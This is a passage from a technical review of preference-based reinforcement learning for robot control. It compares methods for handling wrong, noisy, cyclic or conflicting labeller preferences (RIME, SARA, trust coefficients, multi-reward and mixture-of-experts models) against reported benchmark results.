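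| Loss | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Label smoothing | 0.681 | 0.903 | 0.943 |
| Allowance for random answers | 0.606 | 0.439 | 0.107 |

Smoothing hardly weakens the wrong labels, and it shrinks the scores further. With a true difference of 3 and 10 per cent flips, the learned difference is 1.83 with the ordinary loss, 1.56 with smoothing and 2.22 with the allowance. An allowance that matched the flip rate exactly would recover 3. However, the allowance weakens a correct label just as much when the model has the pair badly wrong, so such mistakes are slow to correct.

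### Scripted labellers that make mistakes

Early experiments with scripted labellers mostly used ones that were never wrong. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made them less perfect, changing one thing at a time:

- The random labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so it errs most often on close pairs.
- The mistaken labeller reverses 10 per cent of its answers, whatever the clips show.
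- The skipping labeller gives no answer if both clips have a low return.
- The tie-giving labeller calls a tie if the returns are close, and the program records a half-and-half label.
- The short-sighted labeller gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last step counts in full, a step ten earlier counts for 35 per cent and the first step for less than 1 per cent.

The labeller's thresholds for skipping a pair and for calling a tie were 10 per cent of the current agent's average reward over a clip of that length, so they rose as the agent improved.

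Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. The better method, PEBBLE, first rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips are varied. It also rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both methods worked fairly well when the answers were correct, including ties and skips, but often did badly with the random and mistaken labellers.

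How much harm wrong labels do depends on the task. When Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE, flipping 10 per cent of the labels reduced the average return of Quadruped, a four-legged robot, from 620 to 292. The return of Walker, a two-legged robot, fell only from 877 to 749, and the success rate on a button-pressing task fell from 100 to 93 per cent.

Label smoothing brought only marginal gains in the B-Pref experiments, which fits the calculation above. Lee and colleagues say their smoothing follows the 2017 paper, but that paper allows for random answers by adjusting the prediction rather than the label, so the B-Pref result doesn't test that method.

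On Quadruped, a labeller that gave ties or skipped pairs was more useful than one that always named the correct winner. Cheng and colleagues found the same order, with average returns over five runs of 743 with ties (standard deviation 107), 776 with skips (66) and 620 with neither (194). With deviations this large, their results alone would not be conclusive. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing pairs with uncertain predictions produced more ties than choosing at random, yet trained better agents. A method for choosing pairs can therefore be useful even if many of the pairs it chooses are labelled as ties.

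### Keep, drop or flip

*RIME* tries to find the wrong labels during training. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained model is suspect.

The program measures the contradiction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the prediction. For a label that names a winner, this is simply −log of the probability that the model gave to the label, which is the logistic loss. Each time new answers arrive, the program sorts all the labels by two thresholds:

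1. It keeps a label if the divergence is below the lower threshold.
2. It flips a label if the divergence is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9, which means that the model gave the label a probability below one in a thousand.
3. It drops everything in between, at least until the next round.

The lower threshold depends on ρ, the largest loss on a correct label. If ρ is 0.3, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.74. A wrong label is the reverse of a correct one, so its probability is at most 0.26 and its loss is at least 1.35. A threshold of 1.35 would then separate correct labels from wrong ones perfectly. In general, the smallest loss on a wrong label is about −ln ρ + ρ/2.

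ρ is unknown, so the program uses the largest divergence among the labels it trusted in the previous round in its place. It adds a tolerance proportional to the spread of the divergences, because a changing agent keeps producing unfamiliar clips. The tolerance starts high and shrinks during training.

A reward model that starts out poor would misjudge which labels to trust and then learn from the wrong ones. RIME therefore trains the reward model, before the first comparison, to predict the bonus that the agent receives for exploring. This "warm start" gives the model no information about the task, but it avoids starting from random scores and makes the change from exploration to training less abrupt.

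Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, at three flip rates. The table shows average returns for the two walking robots and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks, over five runs.

| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
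| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| | RIME | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME tolerated having 20 per cent of labels flipped in most tasks. At 30 per cent, its advantage disappeared on Quadruped and reversed on Hammer. Doubling the number of labels at that error rate raised RIME's scores to 741 on Walker, 301 on Quadruped and 80 per cent on Button Press, while PEBBLE reached 431, 165 and 22 per cent.

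The researchers also added simpler remedies to PEBBLE at a flip rate of 30 per cent, using at least twice as many labels as in the table above. One was the loss 1 − σ(Δ), which equals Soft-TAC with α = ½ up to a constant factor. Another, adaptive denoising training, drops the labels with the highest loss and gradually increases the share it drops, up to 30 per cent.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
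|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22% ± 14 | 9% ± 5 |
| with label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28% ± 21 | 4% ± 2 |
| with the loss 1 − σ(Δ) | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71% ± 31 | 18% ± 27 |
| with adaptive denoising | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74% ± 21 | 38% ± 26 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80% ± 28 | 59% ± 42 |

Smoothing failed again. The bounded loss, which takes one line of code, closed most of the gap on Button Press, and adaptive denoising came close to RIME on two of the four tasks. The standard deviations are so large that the ranking of the better methods is uncertain on every task except Walker.

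On Walker with 30 per cent of labels wrong, the full RIME method scored 741. It scored 693 without its label-flipping step, 492 without the lower threshold and 457 without the warm start. On Button Press, which had 20 times as many labels, removing the warm start did much less harm than removing the lower threshold. Flipping some labels instead of dropping them therefore helped somewhat, but the main gain on both tasks came from not training on suspect labels.

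When more than 40 per cent of labels were flipped, extra labels helped little. On Walker with 45 per cent flipped, RIME's return rose from 164 with 1,000 labels to 313 with 10,000. At 50 per cent, where the labels are pure noise, the return with 10,000 labels was still 217, so most of the 313 may not be due to the labels. By the rough rule above, ten times as many labels would be far too few at 45 per cent.

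Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned repeated backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. On a running robot, RIME failed even with 1,000 labels when 40 per cent of them were flipped at random, so the students' answers were probably much more informative than labels with that rate of random flips. Some of the contradictory answers may not have been mistakes, because people can sensibly judge a backflip by criteria other than the experts' formula.

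### Comparing each clip with everything people liked

RIME needs a stream of new answers during training. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, propose a method for fixed datasets, called SARA, which gives up on pairs altogether. It works as follows:

1. The program splits every pair and puts the winners in a preferred set and the losers in a non-preferred set. Both clips of a tie go into both sets.
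2. A first network turns each clip into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it.
3. The program divides each set at random into two halves, and a second network turns each half into a single vector.
4. Training moves the vectors of the two preferred halves closer together, does the same for the two non-preferred halves, and moves preferred and non-preferred vectors apart. The program divides the sets afresh in every pass through the data.
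5. After training, the second network turns the whole preferred set into one fixed vector.
6. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for the trajectory so far. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In SARA, a reversed label only puts one poor clip among many good ones and one good clip among many poor ones. If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, nine tenths of the clips in the preferred set are still true winners, and the two halves of that set resemble each other mainly in what most of its clips share.

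SARA's drawback is that it does not use the record of which clip beat which, so a mediocre walk that beat a fall counts as preferred, and a good walk that lost to an excellent one counts as non-preferred. When the labels are reliable, this throws away useful information.

Rajaram and colleagues reversed some of the labels in datasets of 100 to 500 human comparisons, then trained agents on fixed collections of robot trajectories. Preference Transformer is a reward model trained with the logistic loss, and DPPO learns a policy without a reward model. The table shows the reported returns averaged over six tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's return.

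| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| with adaptive denoising | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

SARA's average hardly changed when up to 20 per cent of the labels were flipped. It beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 combinations of task and flip rate, and beat Preference Transformer with adaptive denoising in 18. Both results are statistically significant by the paper's test, though the test treats the four flip rates of one task as independent evidence. Adaptive denoising helped at flip rates of 20 and 40 per cent, but did slightly worse than no denoising at 0 and 10 per cent, where more of the labels it dropped would have been correct.

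In this experiment, flipping 10 per cent of the labels did not harm the standard reward model on average, unlike in the PEBBLE results. One reason may be that an agent trained on a fixed collection of trajectories can't go beyond them to exploit errors in the reward. On some tasks, the learned reward hardly affected the agent's score. For one walking dataset with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the step rewards from Preference Transformer had a correlation of −0.14 with the true rewards, but the agent still scored 93.7.

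The correlations themselves are therefore better evidence for SARA. On the same dataset, Preference Transformer's correlation fell from 0.50 with no added flips to 0.11 at a flip rate of 20 per cent, while SARA's fell from 0.84 to 0.81. SARA had the highest correlation for every task and flip rate, though on some tasks all the correlations were close to zero or varied widely between runs.

Rajaram and colleagues kept the vectors for single clips but replaced the comparison of sets with a Bradley–Terry reward model. This lowered the return from 82.9 to 64.2 on one hopping dataset with 20 per cent of its labels flipped, but made little difference on two datasets with many expert trajectories.

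### Errors that depend on what the clips show

All these tests flipped labels at random, but people are more likely to confuse two similar clips than a walk and a fall. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study errors whose probability depends on the clips. They replace the constant ε with a function of the two trajectories and compare several versions:

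- Similarity noise affects pairs of trajectories that are close together, either in their raw observations and actions or in the summary vectors of a separate network.
- Magnitude noise affects pairs in which the robot uses very different amounts of force.
- Margin-dependent noise reverses the labels of the pairs to which the reward model currently gives the closest scores.
- Hybrid noise combines the last of these with similarity or magnitude.

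RIME and three methods without denoising, including PEBBLE, were trained on three simulated robots. The table shows final returns on HalfCheetah, a running robot, when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

| Which labels are wrong | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 309 ± 102 | 234 ± 145 |
| Similar trajectories | 270 ± 161 | 231 ± 102 |
| Large differences in force | 114 ± 68 | 135 ± 110 |
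| Closest scores | 2 ± 5 | 188 ± 158 |
| Similar trajectories and close scores | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 280 ± 206 |

The last kind of noise stopped RIME from learning anything, while PEBBLE did at least as well as it did with random errors. When two clips have nearly equal scores, the model gives either label a probability of about one half, so the loss is about 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong. RIME therefore can't detect the wrong labels from their loss, so it keeps them and drops others.

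Margin-dependent noise also breaks the assumption behind the flip calculation. The error rate is 40 per cent overall, but 100 per cent among the closest pairs and zero elsewhere. Because ε is above one half for the closest pairs, even a hinge loss would learn to reverse their order. Human errors are unlikely to be this extreme, since someone who can't tell two clips apart should still be right about half the time, and people don't know which pairs the model scores as close.

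Errors that depended only on how similar the two trajectories were did much less harm on HalfCheetah. On Walker with 40 per cent errors, RIME scored higher with these errors (360 ± 166) than with random ones (120 ± 104). Similar trajectories usually have similar returns, so putting them in the wrong order does little harm.

Across the three robots, RIME's average return was lower with structured noise than with random noise in 83 per cent of comparisons at a 10 per cent error rate, 46 per cent at 20 per cent, 75 per cent at 30 per cent and 67 per cent at 40 per cent. If the kind of noise made no difference, the figure would be about half. Many of the individual comparisons are weak evidence, because each average comes from five runs and the standard deviation is often more than a third of the average, but the collapse on HalfCheetah is too large to be chance.

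Li and colleagues report that methods without denoising often did better than RIME, with at least one of the three beating it in 94 per cent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped. But if all four methods were equally good, at least one of the others would beat RIME 75 per cent of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts against it. On Quadruped, RIME had a higher average than PEBBLE for every kind of noise at error rates of 10 and 20 per cent.

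### A labeller that was wrong 46 per cent of the time

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models from the Qwen2.5-VL family as labellers, which picked the image closer to the goal from each pair. One task was CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, mislabelled 46 per cent of the pairs, but an agent trained on its labels still balanced the pole reasonably well, with a return of −201. When the labels had random errors at the same rate, the agent failed completely, with a return of −2,237.

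The model's errors fell mostly on pairs of images in which the pole had almost the same angle. This matters because the pairs that clearly differ are the informative ones. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs look nearly identical and 10 clearly differ. A labeller who guesses on the 90 and gets one of the 10 wrong makes about 46 errors, yet 9 of the 10 informative labels are correct. If the 46 errors were spread at random over all 100 pairs, only about 5 of those 10 labels would be correct.

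An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful a labeller is. But the benefit didn't appear in every test. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, mislabelled 7 per cent of CartPole pairs, and its labels gave a return of −158, whereas random errors at that rate gave −22. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so the difference could be due to chance.

In the other task, a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal. The three models were wrong on 30 to 46 per cent of pairs, and the arm failed to learn the task both from their labels and from labels with random errors at the same rates. Some of the models' errors again involved similar images, but others came from misinterpreting the scene. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model's answer treated it as out of view. Such an error does far more damage than confusing two similar angles, because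 it concerns the event that should be rewarded.

### Why filters struggle with close pairs

RIME's argument for its threshold holds only if the model already ranks every correctly labelled pair in the right order. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, the correct label has a loss above 0.693 and the wrong label has a loss below it, so the filter favours the wrong label.

In the runs with 30 per cent flips, RIME's lower threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press. RIME therefore kept a label only if the model gave it a probability of at least 38 per cent on Walker and 49 per cent on Button Press. On Button Press, this meant it kept almost no labels that the model disagreed with. Suppose clip A is better than clip B, but the model puts B ahead by 0.6. On either task, RIME drops the correct label, which has a loss of 1.04, and keeps the wrong one, which has a loss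 of 0.44. Training on the wrong label then makes the model more confident in its mistake.

Wrong labels on obvious pairs are usually easy to detect, because the model soon ranks these pairs correctly and a reversed label stands out. But a label that agrees with a confident prediction changes the model little. As the agent improves, its clips become more alike, and progress depends more on close pairs for which the model's predictions are unreliable.

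Cheng and colleagues' tests of fixed thresholds show that excessive filtering can lower returns. On Walker with 30 per cent flips, a strict threshold of 0.5 gave a return of 98, and a looser one of 1.1 gave 468. With the warm start but no filtering or flipping, the return was 483. On Button Press, however, every fixed threshold did better than no filter, so whether filtering helps depends on the task and probably on how many labels can be spared.

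Labels can also be filtered using the trajectories instead of the model's predictions. Li and colleagues added a rule to RIME that gives less weight to pairs of similar trajectories, or removes them, regardless of the label. On Walker with similarity noise, this consistently beat ordinary RIME when the program was given the error rate and removed that share of the pairs. Keeping only the least similar half helped at error rates of 30 and 40 per cent. The rule doesn't favour labels that agree with the model, but it requires knowing which kinds of pairs are likely to be mislabelled. It also discards the comparisons that could teach the model fine distinctions.

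When two clips have equal scores, a margin of 1 in the shifted logistic loss raises the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference from 0.5 to 0.731, whether the label is right or wrong. If labellers are guessing on close pairs, the margin makes their labels move the scores further without making the labels more informative. The larger margins that *APLOT* gives to harder pairs would have the same effect.

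Combining a margin with a filter can exclude useful labels. If the divergence is calculated with a margin of 1 inside the sigmoid, two clips with equal scores have a loss of 1.313. A threshold of 0.972 would then exclude the pair whichever clip was labelled better, and a label would pass only if the model already scored the preferred clip at least 0.5 higher. This follows from the arithmetic alone, since none of these experiments combined the two. The filter should therefore use the ordinary prediction, with the margin added only to the training loss. For near-ties, it is safer to use a margin close to zero or to let labellers call a tie so that they don't have to guess.

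## What happens when labellers contradict themselves or each other?

Labels can contradict one another even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the answers are A over B, B over C and C over A. One person may have changed their mind between questions, one person may hold all three preferences at once, or three people who want different things may have given one answer each. No set of scores can match all three answers in any of these cases, but the best remedy depends on the cause.

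### The same question twice

A score handles contradictions best when one person answers the same question differently on two occasions. In the trial by Lyu and colleagues, people with the plain interface gave the same answer to 79 per cent of repeated pairs. If all the pairs were equally hard, we would expect that rate from people who pick their usual favourite 88 per cent of the time. A score difference of 2.0 corresponds to that 88 per cent, since σ(2.0) is 0.88.

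The method works less well when a labeller's preferences change for a reason. Suppose someone prefers A on five occasions, learns what the robot can do, and prefers B on the next five. The logistic loss doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the fitted difference between A and B is 0, as if the person had been guessing. The later answers are probably the better guide, but relying on them would require detecting when the person's standards changed.

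### What a cycle does to the scores

Let a, b and c be the scores of the three clips. The three differences that the labels ask for always add up to zero:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

The margin ranking loss for each pair is at least m − Δ, where Δ is the score difference. The three differences sum to zero, so the total loss is at least 3m, and it is exactly 3m whenever no difference exceeds m. Many different sets of scores meet this condition. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so its total reaches its minimum of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, only when all three scores are equal.

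| Scores of A, B and C | Margin ranking, m = 1 | Logistic | Soft-TAC, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.08 | 3 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 2.26 | 2.84 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.44 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 5 | 4.27 | 2.07 |

With the hinge loss, the pushes on each clip's score cancel as long as all the score differences are below the margin, so the cycle leaves the scores wherever the other comparisons, or the random starting values, have put them. The logistic loss pulls the three scores together, which weakens any order that other comparisons support. Minimising Soft-TAC, the bounded loss of Muslimani and colleagues, tends to satisfy two of the three answers and violate the third. The loss is the same whichever answer is violated, so chance determines which clip comes first.

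Real cycles are seldom so even. Suppose 90 per cent of answers favour A over B, 60 per cent favour B over C and 60 per cent favour C over A, with equally many answers for each pair. The best logistic fit scores A at 0.42, C at 0 and B at −0.42. Because the preference for A over B is so strong, the model reverses both weaker preferences, predicting that 60 per cent will prefer C to B and 60 per cent will prefer A to C.

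### Three consistent people, one cycle

A group can produce a cycle although every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three labellers rank the clips by different qualities.

| Labeller | Judges by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | A | B | C |
| 2 | Stability | C | A | B |
| 3 | Position reached | B | C | A |

In this example, three labellers each compare clips A, B and C in pairs. Labellers 1 and 2 prefer A to B, labellers 1 and 3 prefer B to C, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, with the remaining labeller disagreeing each time. Taking the majority answer as the label, a common way to remove mistakes, produces a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. Fitting the logistic loss to all nine answers gives the three clips equal scores, although no labeller is indifferent between any two of them.

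A single labeller can also prefer clip A to clip B, B to C, and C to A. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a labeller who compares clips on three qualities and chooses whichever clip is better on two of them.

Disagreement matters even when the preferences don't form a cycle. If 60 per cent of people want a robot to walk fast and 40 per cent want it to walk steadily, the fast clip scores 0.41 higher. An agent that maximises this score always walks fast, just as it would if everyone wanted speed.

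### How often do people's preferences form cycles?

Because people's answers vary, researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical methods, distinguishes three conditions on how often they must then prefer A to C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50 per cent.
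- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 60 per cent, the smaller of the two figures.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80 per cent, the larger of the two.

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still. It multiplies the odds, 1.5 and 4, to get 6, so the figure must be 86 per cent. Any model that gives each item one score implies at least the weak condition, provided that higher-scored items win more often. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the fitted scores are hard to interpret when that condition fails.

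Most of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, who found plenty of evidence that people break the strong condition but little that they break the weak one. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's 1969 experiments and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of cycles in individuals' preferences. A person who switches between several consistent rankings can look intransitive, just as the three labellers above do when a program pools their answers. *Risky decision making* raises this possibility for Tversky's data and adds that later studies failed to replicate the intransitive pattern.

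But some sets of options do produce cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which each tends to beat the next, and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed more sensitive tests and found substantial intransitivity in real datasets where nobody had noticed it. They add that researchers rarely check for intransitivity.

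Counting cycles also requires a baseline. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and someone with a consistent ranking who errs on 10 per cent of pairs produces one in 9 per cent of triples. A few cycles in a set of robot comparisons are therefore weak evidence against a consistent ranking. On this evidence, a single score will usually order trajectories correctly for one person, but the probabilities it predicts and the distances between scores that depend on them are less trustworthy.

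### Trusting, ignoring or flipping a labeller

If some labellers are more reliable than others, a program can give each of them a rationality coefficient. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let this coefficient be negative. Labeller k prefers the first trajectory with probability

P = σ(αₖΔ)

Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B, but a labeller says that B is better. If the labeller's α is 1, the answer lowers A's lead. If α is 0, the answer has no effect. If α is −1, the answer raises A's lead, because the program treats it as reversed, as it would be if the labeller had confused the two buttons.

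The program learns the coefficients and the reward model together. A labeller's coefficient, α, rises when their answers agree with the current scores and falls when they disagree. Hosseini and colleagues rescale the coefficients so that the largest always has size 1, and they give the answers of labellers with small coefficients even less weight.

The program uses the scores to estimate each labeller's coefficient and uses the labellers' choices to learn the scores, so the problem is circular. Reversing the sign of every score and every coefficient leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the right version can't be determined from the labels alone. The researchers therefore start with equal coefficients and every score at zero. This makes the first update an ordinary Bradley–Terry step, whose direction is set by the majority of labels.

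The test used artificial trajectories and four simulated labellers, each of which labelled a separate set of 256 pairs. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned scores correlated above 0.5 with the true scores.

| Labellers | Scores start at zero | Large random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 backwards | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 backwards | 0% | 62.5% |

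With ten labellers, the method found the right direction in about 99 per cent of runs when reliable labellers outnumbered those who answered backwards. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal. If a labeller answered backwards only some of the time, the program mostly ignored their answers instead of flipping them.

Hosseini and colleagues then added the method to PEBBLE and tested it on simulated robots, with three reliable scripted labellers and one that reversed its answers. When these answers are pooled, 25 per cent of them are flipped. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the new method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, RIME about half as often and PEBBLE almost never. In a running task, the new method reached a return of about 800, compared with at most 570 for the others. The gaps were much smaller when the fourth labeller answered at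 random instead. RIME and PEBBLE don't use the labellers' identities, so part of the new method's advantage comes from this extra information.

A backwards labeller can be more useful than a random one. With two reliable and three random labellers, a walking robot had a return of 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random labeller with a backwards one raised the return to 533, although the difference had almost disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

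### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when labellers differ in reliability, asking a less rational one can be more informative. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers' mistakes provide information about how far apart two clips are in reward.

Suppose it is already clear that clip A is better than clip B, but not whether the difference is 1 or 3. A careful labeller, with β = 4, chooses A 98 per cent of the time if the difference is 1 and almost always if it is 3, so their answers hardly distinguish the two cases. A less careful labeller, with β = 1, chooses A 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 1 and 95 per cent if it is 3, so their answers distinguish the cases better. If it isn't yet clear which clip is better, the careful labeller's answers are more useful.

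Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 labellers, with β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants described by three features. Before each of 100 questions, the program chose the labeller whose answer would, in expectation, improve its estimate the most. Over 100 repetitions, this gave better estimates than always choosing the most rational labeller, always choosing one with β = 1, or choosing at random. The program chose more rational labellers early on and less rational ones later.

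The result depends on strong assumptions. Each labeller's β must be known, and labellers must make more mistakes when the items are closer in value, a pattern that random flips don't follow. All the labellers must also share one reward function, which the trust coefficients require too.

### Unreliable, or after something else?

Suppose three labellers want a robot to walk fast and a fourth wants it to walk slowly. The fourth person prefers one trajectory to another with probability σ(−Δ), where Δ is the difference between their scores under the majority's preferences. Someone who wants speed but answers backwards would give the same probabilities, so the two can't be distinguished however many comparisons are collected. The method of Hosseini and colleagues would count the fourth person's answers as further votes for speed. The researchers warn that flipping a dissenter's answers could override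 valid preferences where people legitimately differ.

A coefficient near zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from a labeller who guesses or from a careful labeller who judges by some quality unrelated to the shared reward. More data can help tell the two apart. If the program repeats some questions, the guesser will give the same answer about half the time, while the careful labeller will nearly always do so. A separate reward model trained on the careful labeller's answers would also predict their later answers better than chance.

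The program needs information from outside the comparisons to resolve the case of the backwards labeller. One option is to include pairs whose right answer doesn't depend on taste. Knox and colleagues did this and removed people who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. Someone who fails these questions has probably misunderstood the task, while someone who passes them and still prefers slow walking probably means it. Asking people what they want would also help.

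Even when labellers share one reward, the data must connect them. Hosseini and colleagues prove that unlimited answers determine the scores and coefficients up to an added constant and a common factor, which may be negative. The proof requires that a chain of comparisons link all the trajectories, and that pairs judged in common link all the labellers whose coefficients aren't zero. In their robot experiments, no two labellers saw the same pair, so the proof doesn't apply, and only the shared network connected the labellers.

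### A reward for each group or person

If labellers want different things, a program can learn several reward functions. This is straightforward when each answer is linked to a labeller and each labeller has given enough answers. If the answers are anonymous, it can be impossible. Suppose half the labellers give trajectories A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 1 and 2. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

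Asking for more than one judgement at a time distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. If each person picks the best of the three clips, B wins 24 per cent of the time in the divided population and 33 per cent in the indifferent one. Linking two answers from the same person also works. In the divided population, 30 per cent of people would prefer A to B and B to C, compared with 25 per cent if everyone were guessing.

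Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, therefore ask anonymous labellers to rank K trajectories. They show that unlimited rankings are enough to recover M reward functions and the share of answers from each group if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets round down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six trajectories are enough for two groups, and eight are enough for up to six. In simulations with two groups and 15 rankings, the typical error of a model with two rewards fell as rankings came in, while that of a model with one reward stayed about the same.

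Two studies also tested the method with people. In one, 24 participants ranked flights in a simulated moon landing under one of two instructions, to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. The program was not given the instruction. In the other, 26 people worked in pairs and ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The program learned faster when it chose each set of trajectories by how much information the ranking was expected to give than when it chose at random. In the landing task, it needed about 35 per cent fewer rankings.

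The method needs to know the number of groups in advance, and ranking six videos takes longer than comparing two. Labelling each answer with a person's name isn't a complete solution either because, as Myers and colleagues point out, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

Separate rewards also require separate training. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, learned a reward model for each of 12 scripted users, who wanted simulated robots to run at different speeds and in different styles. Training a policy for each user from the same starting point took 2.6 hours. Their alternative, CurriPO, took 1.1 hours. It first trains policies for users whose rewards are easy to optimise, then uses those policies as starting points for the others. In the simplest task, it raised the users' average satisfaction from 0.34 to 0.51, so an accurate reward model for each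 user had not been enough to serve everyone well.

### Several reward models in one

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several reward models without tracking who gave each answer. A shared network processes the observations and actions in a clip. Four smaller networks, called experts, combine the two in different ways, and each gives every step a reward. A router then assigns each expert a weight based on the whole clip, and the final reward is the weighted average of the experts' rewards. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for giving some experts more weight than others on average. Without the penalty, one expert soon dominated the average.

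The researchers tested it on fixed collections of trajectories, with labels from 100 people for the running and maze tasks and 10 for the robot-arm tasks. The table gives each task's average score over five runs. The models in the first two columns score each step separately, and the second adds RIME's filter. The one-expert model is otherwise the same as PrefMoE.

| Tasks | Step by step | With RIME's filter | One expert | PrefMoE, four experts |
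|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (6) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (2) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5) | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement over the simplest model came from considering the clip as a whole, which the one-expert version also does. Going from one expert to four added about seven points on the running and maze tasks but only one on the robot-arm tasks. (The paper's text has the one-expert model ahead on the medium-sized maze, but its table shows PrefMoE ahead by 65.1 to 60.4.)

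Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between labellers. Their best evidence is a test on the running tasks that kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of people. With 10 people, one expert did about as well as four, but with 100, four did much better. Extra capacity may explain part of the gain, because four experts have more parameters than one and the researchers don't report results for a single expert of the same total size.

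However, the router's weights depend on the clip and not on the labeller. If one person prefers the faster of two walks and another prefers the steadier one, PrefMoE makes the same prediction for both. Each clip still gets one score, so three answers that form a cycle still have a total logistic loss of at least 2.08. The experts may help the model learn which criterion most people apply to each kind of clip.

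### Preferences without a score

A model that takes both clips and outputs a preference, like the earlier one that scores two videos jointly, can represent a cycle. In the example with three labellers, two thirds prefer A to B, which is 1/6 above an even split. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this excess the preference margin (unlike the margin m, it describes the preference itself). The preference margin is also 1/6 for B over C and for C over A.

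No clip is best, but no policy can beat one that produces each clip a third of the time. Against this mixture, A gains 1/6 against B, loses 1/6 against C and breaks even against itself, for a total of zero, and the same is true of B and C. In general, the aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, such a policy always exists and needs to depend only on the current state, though it may have to choose at random. They also prove that it can be found about as efficiently as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

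They tested their algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, with up to 2,048 steps per episode. Only two tasks had cyclic preferences, and one of these used the two-out-of-three rule. They conclude that the algorithm learned more efficiently than an earlier method, because in 12 of the tasks its confidence interval was either higher than the earlier method's or overlapped it. But an overlap doesn't show an advantage. In the main experiments, they gave the algorithm the preference function instead of having it learn one. They report similar gains with preference models learned from a fixed dataset.

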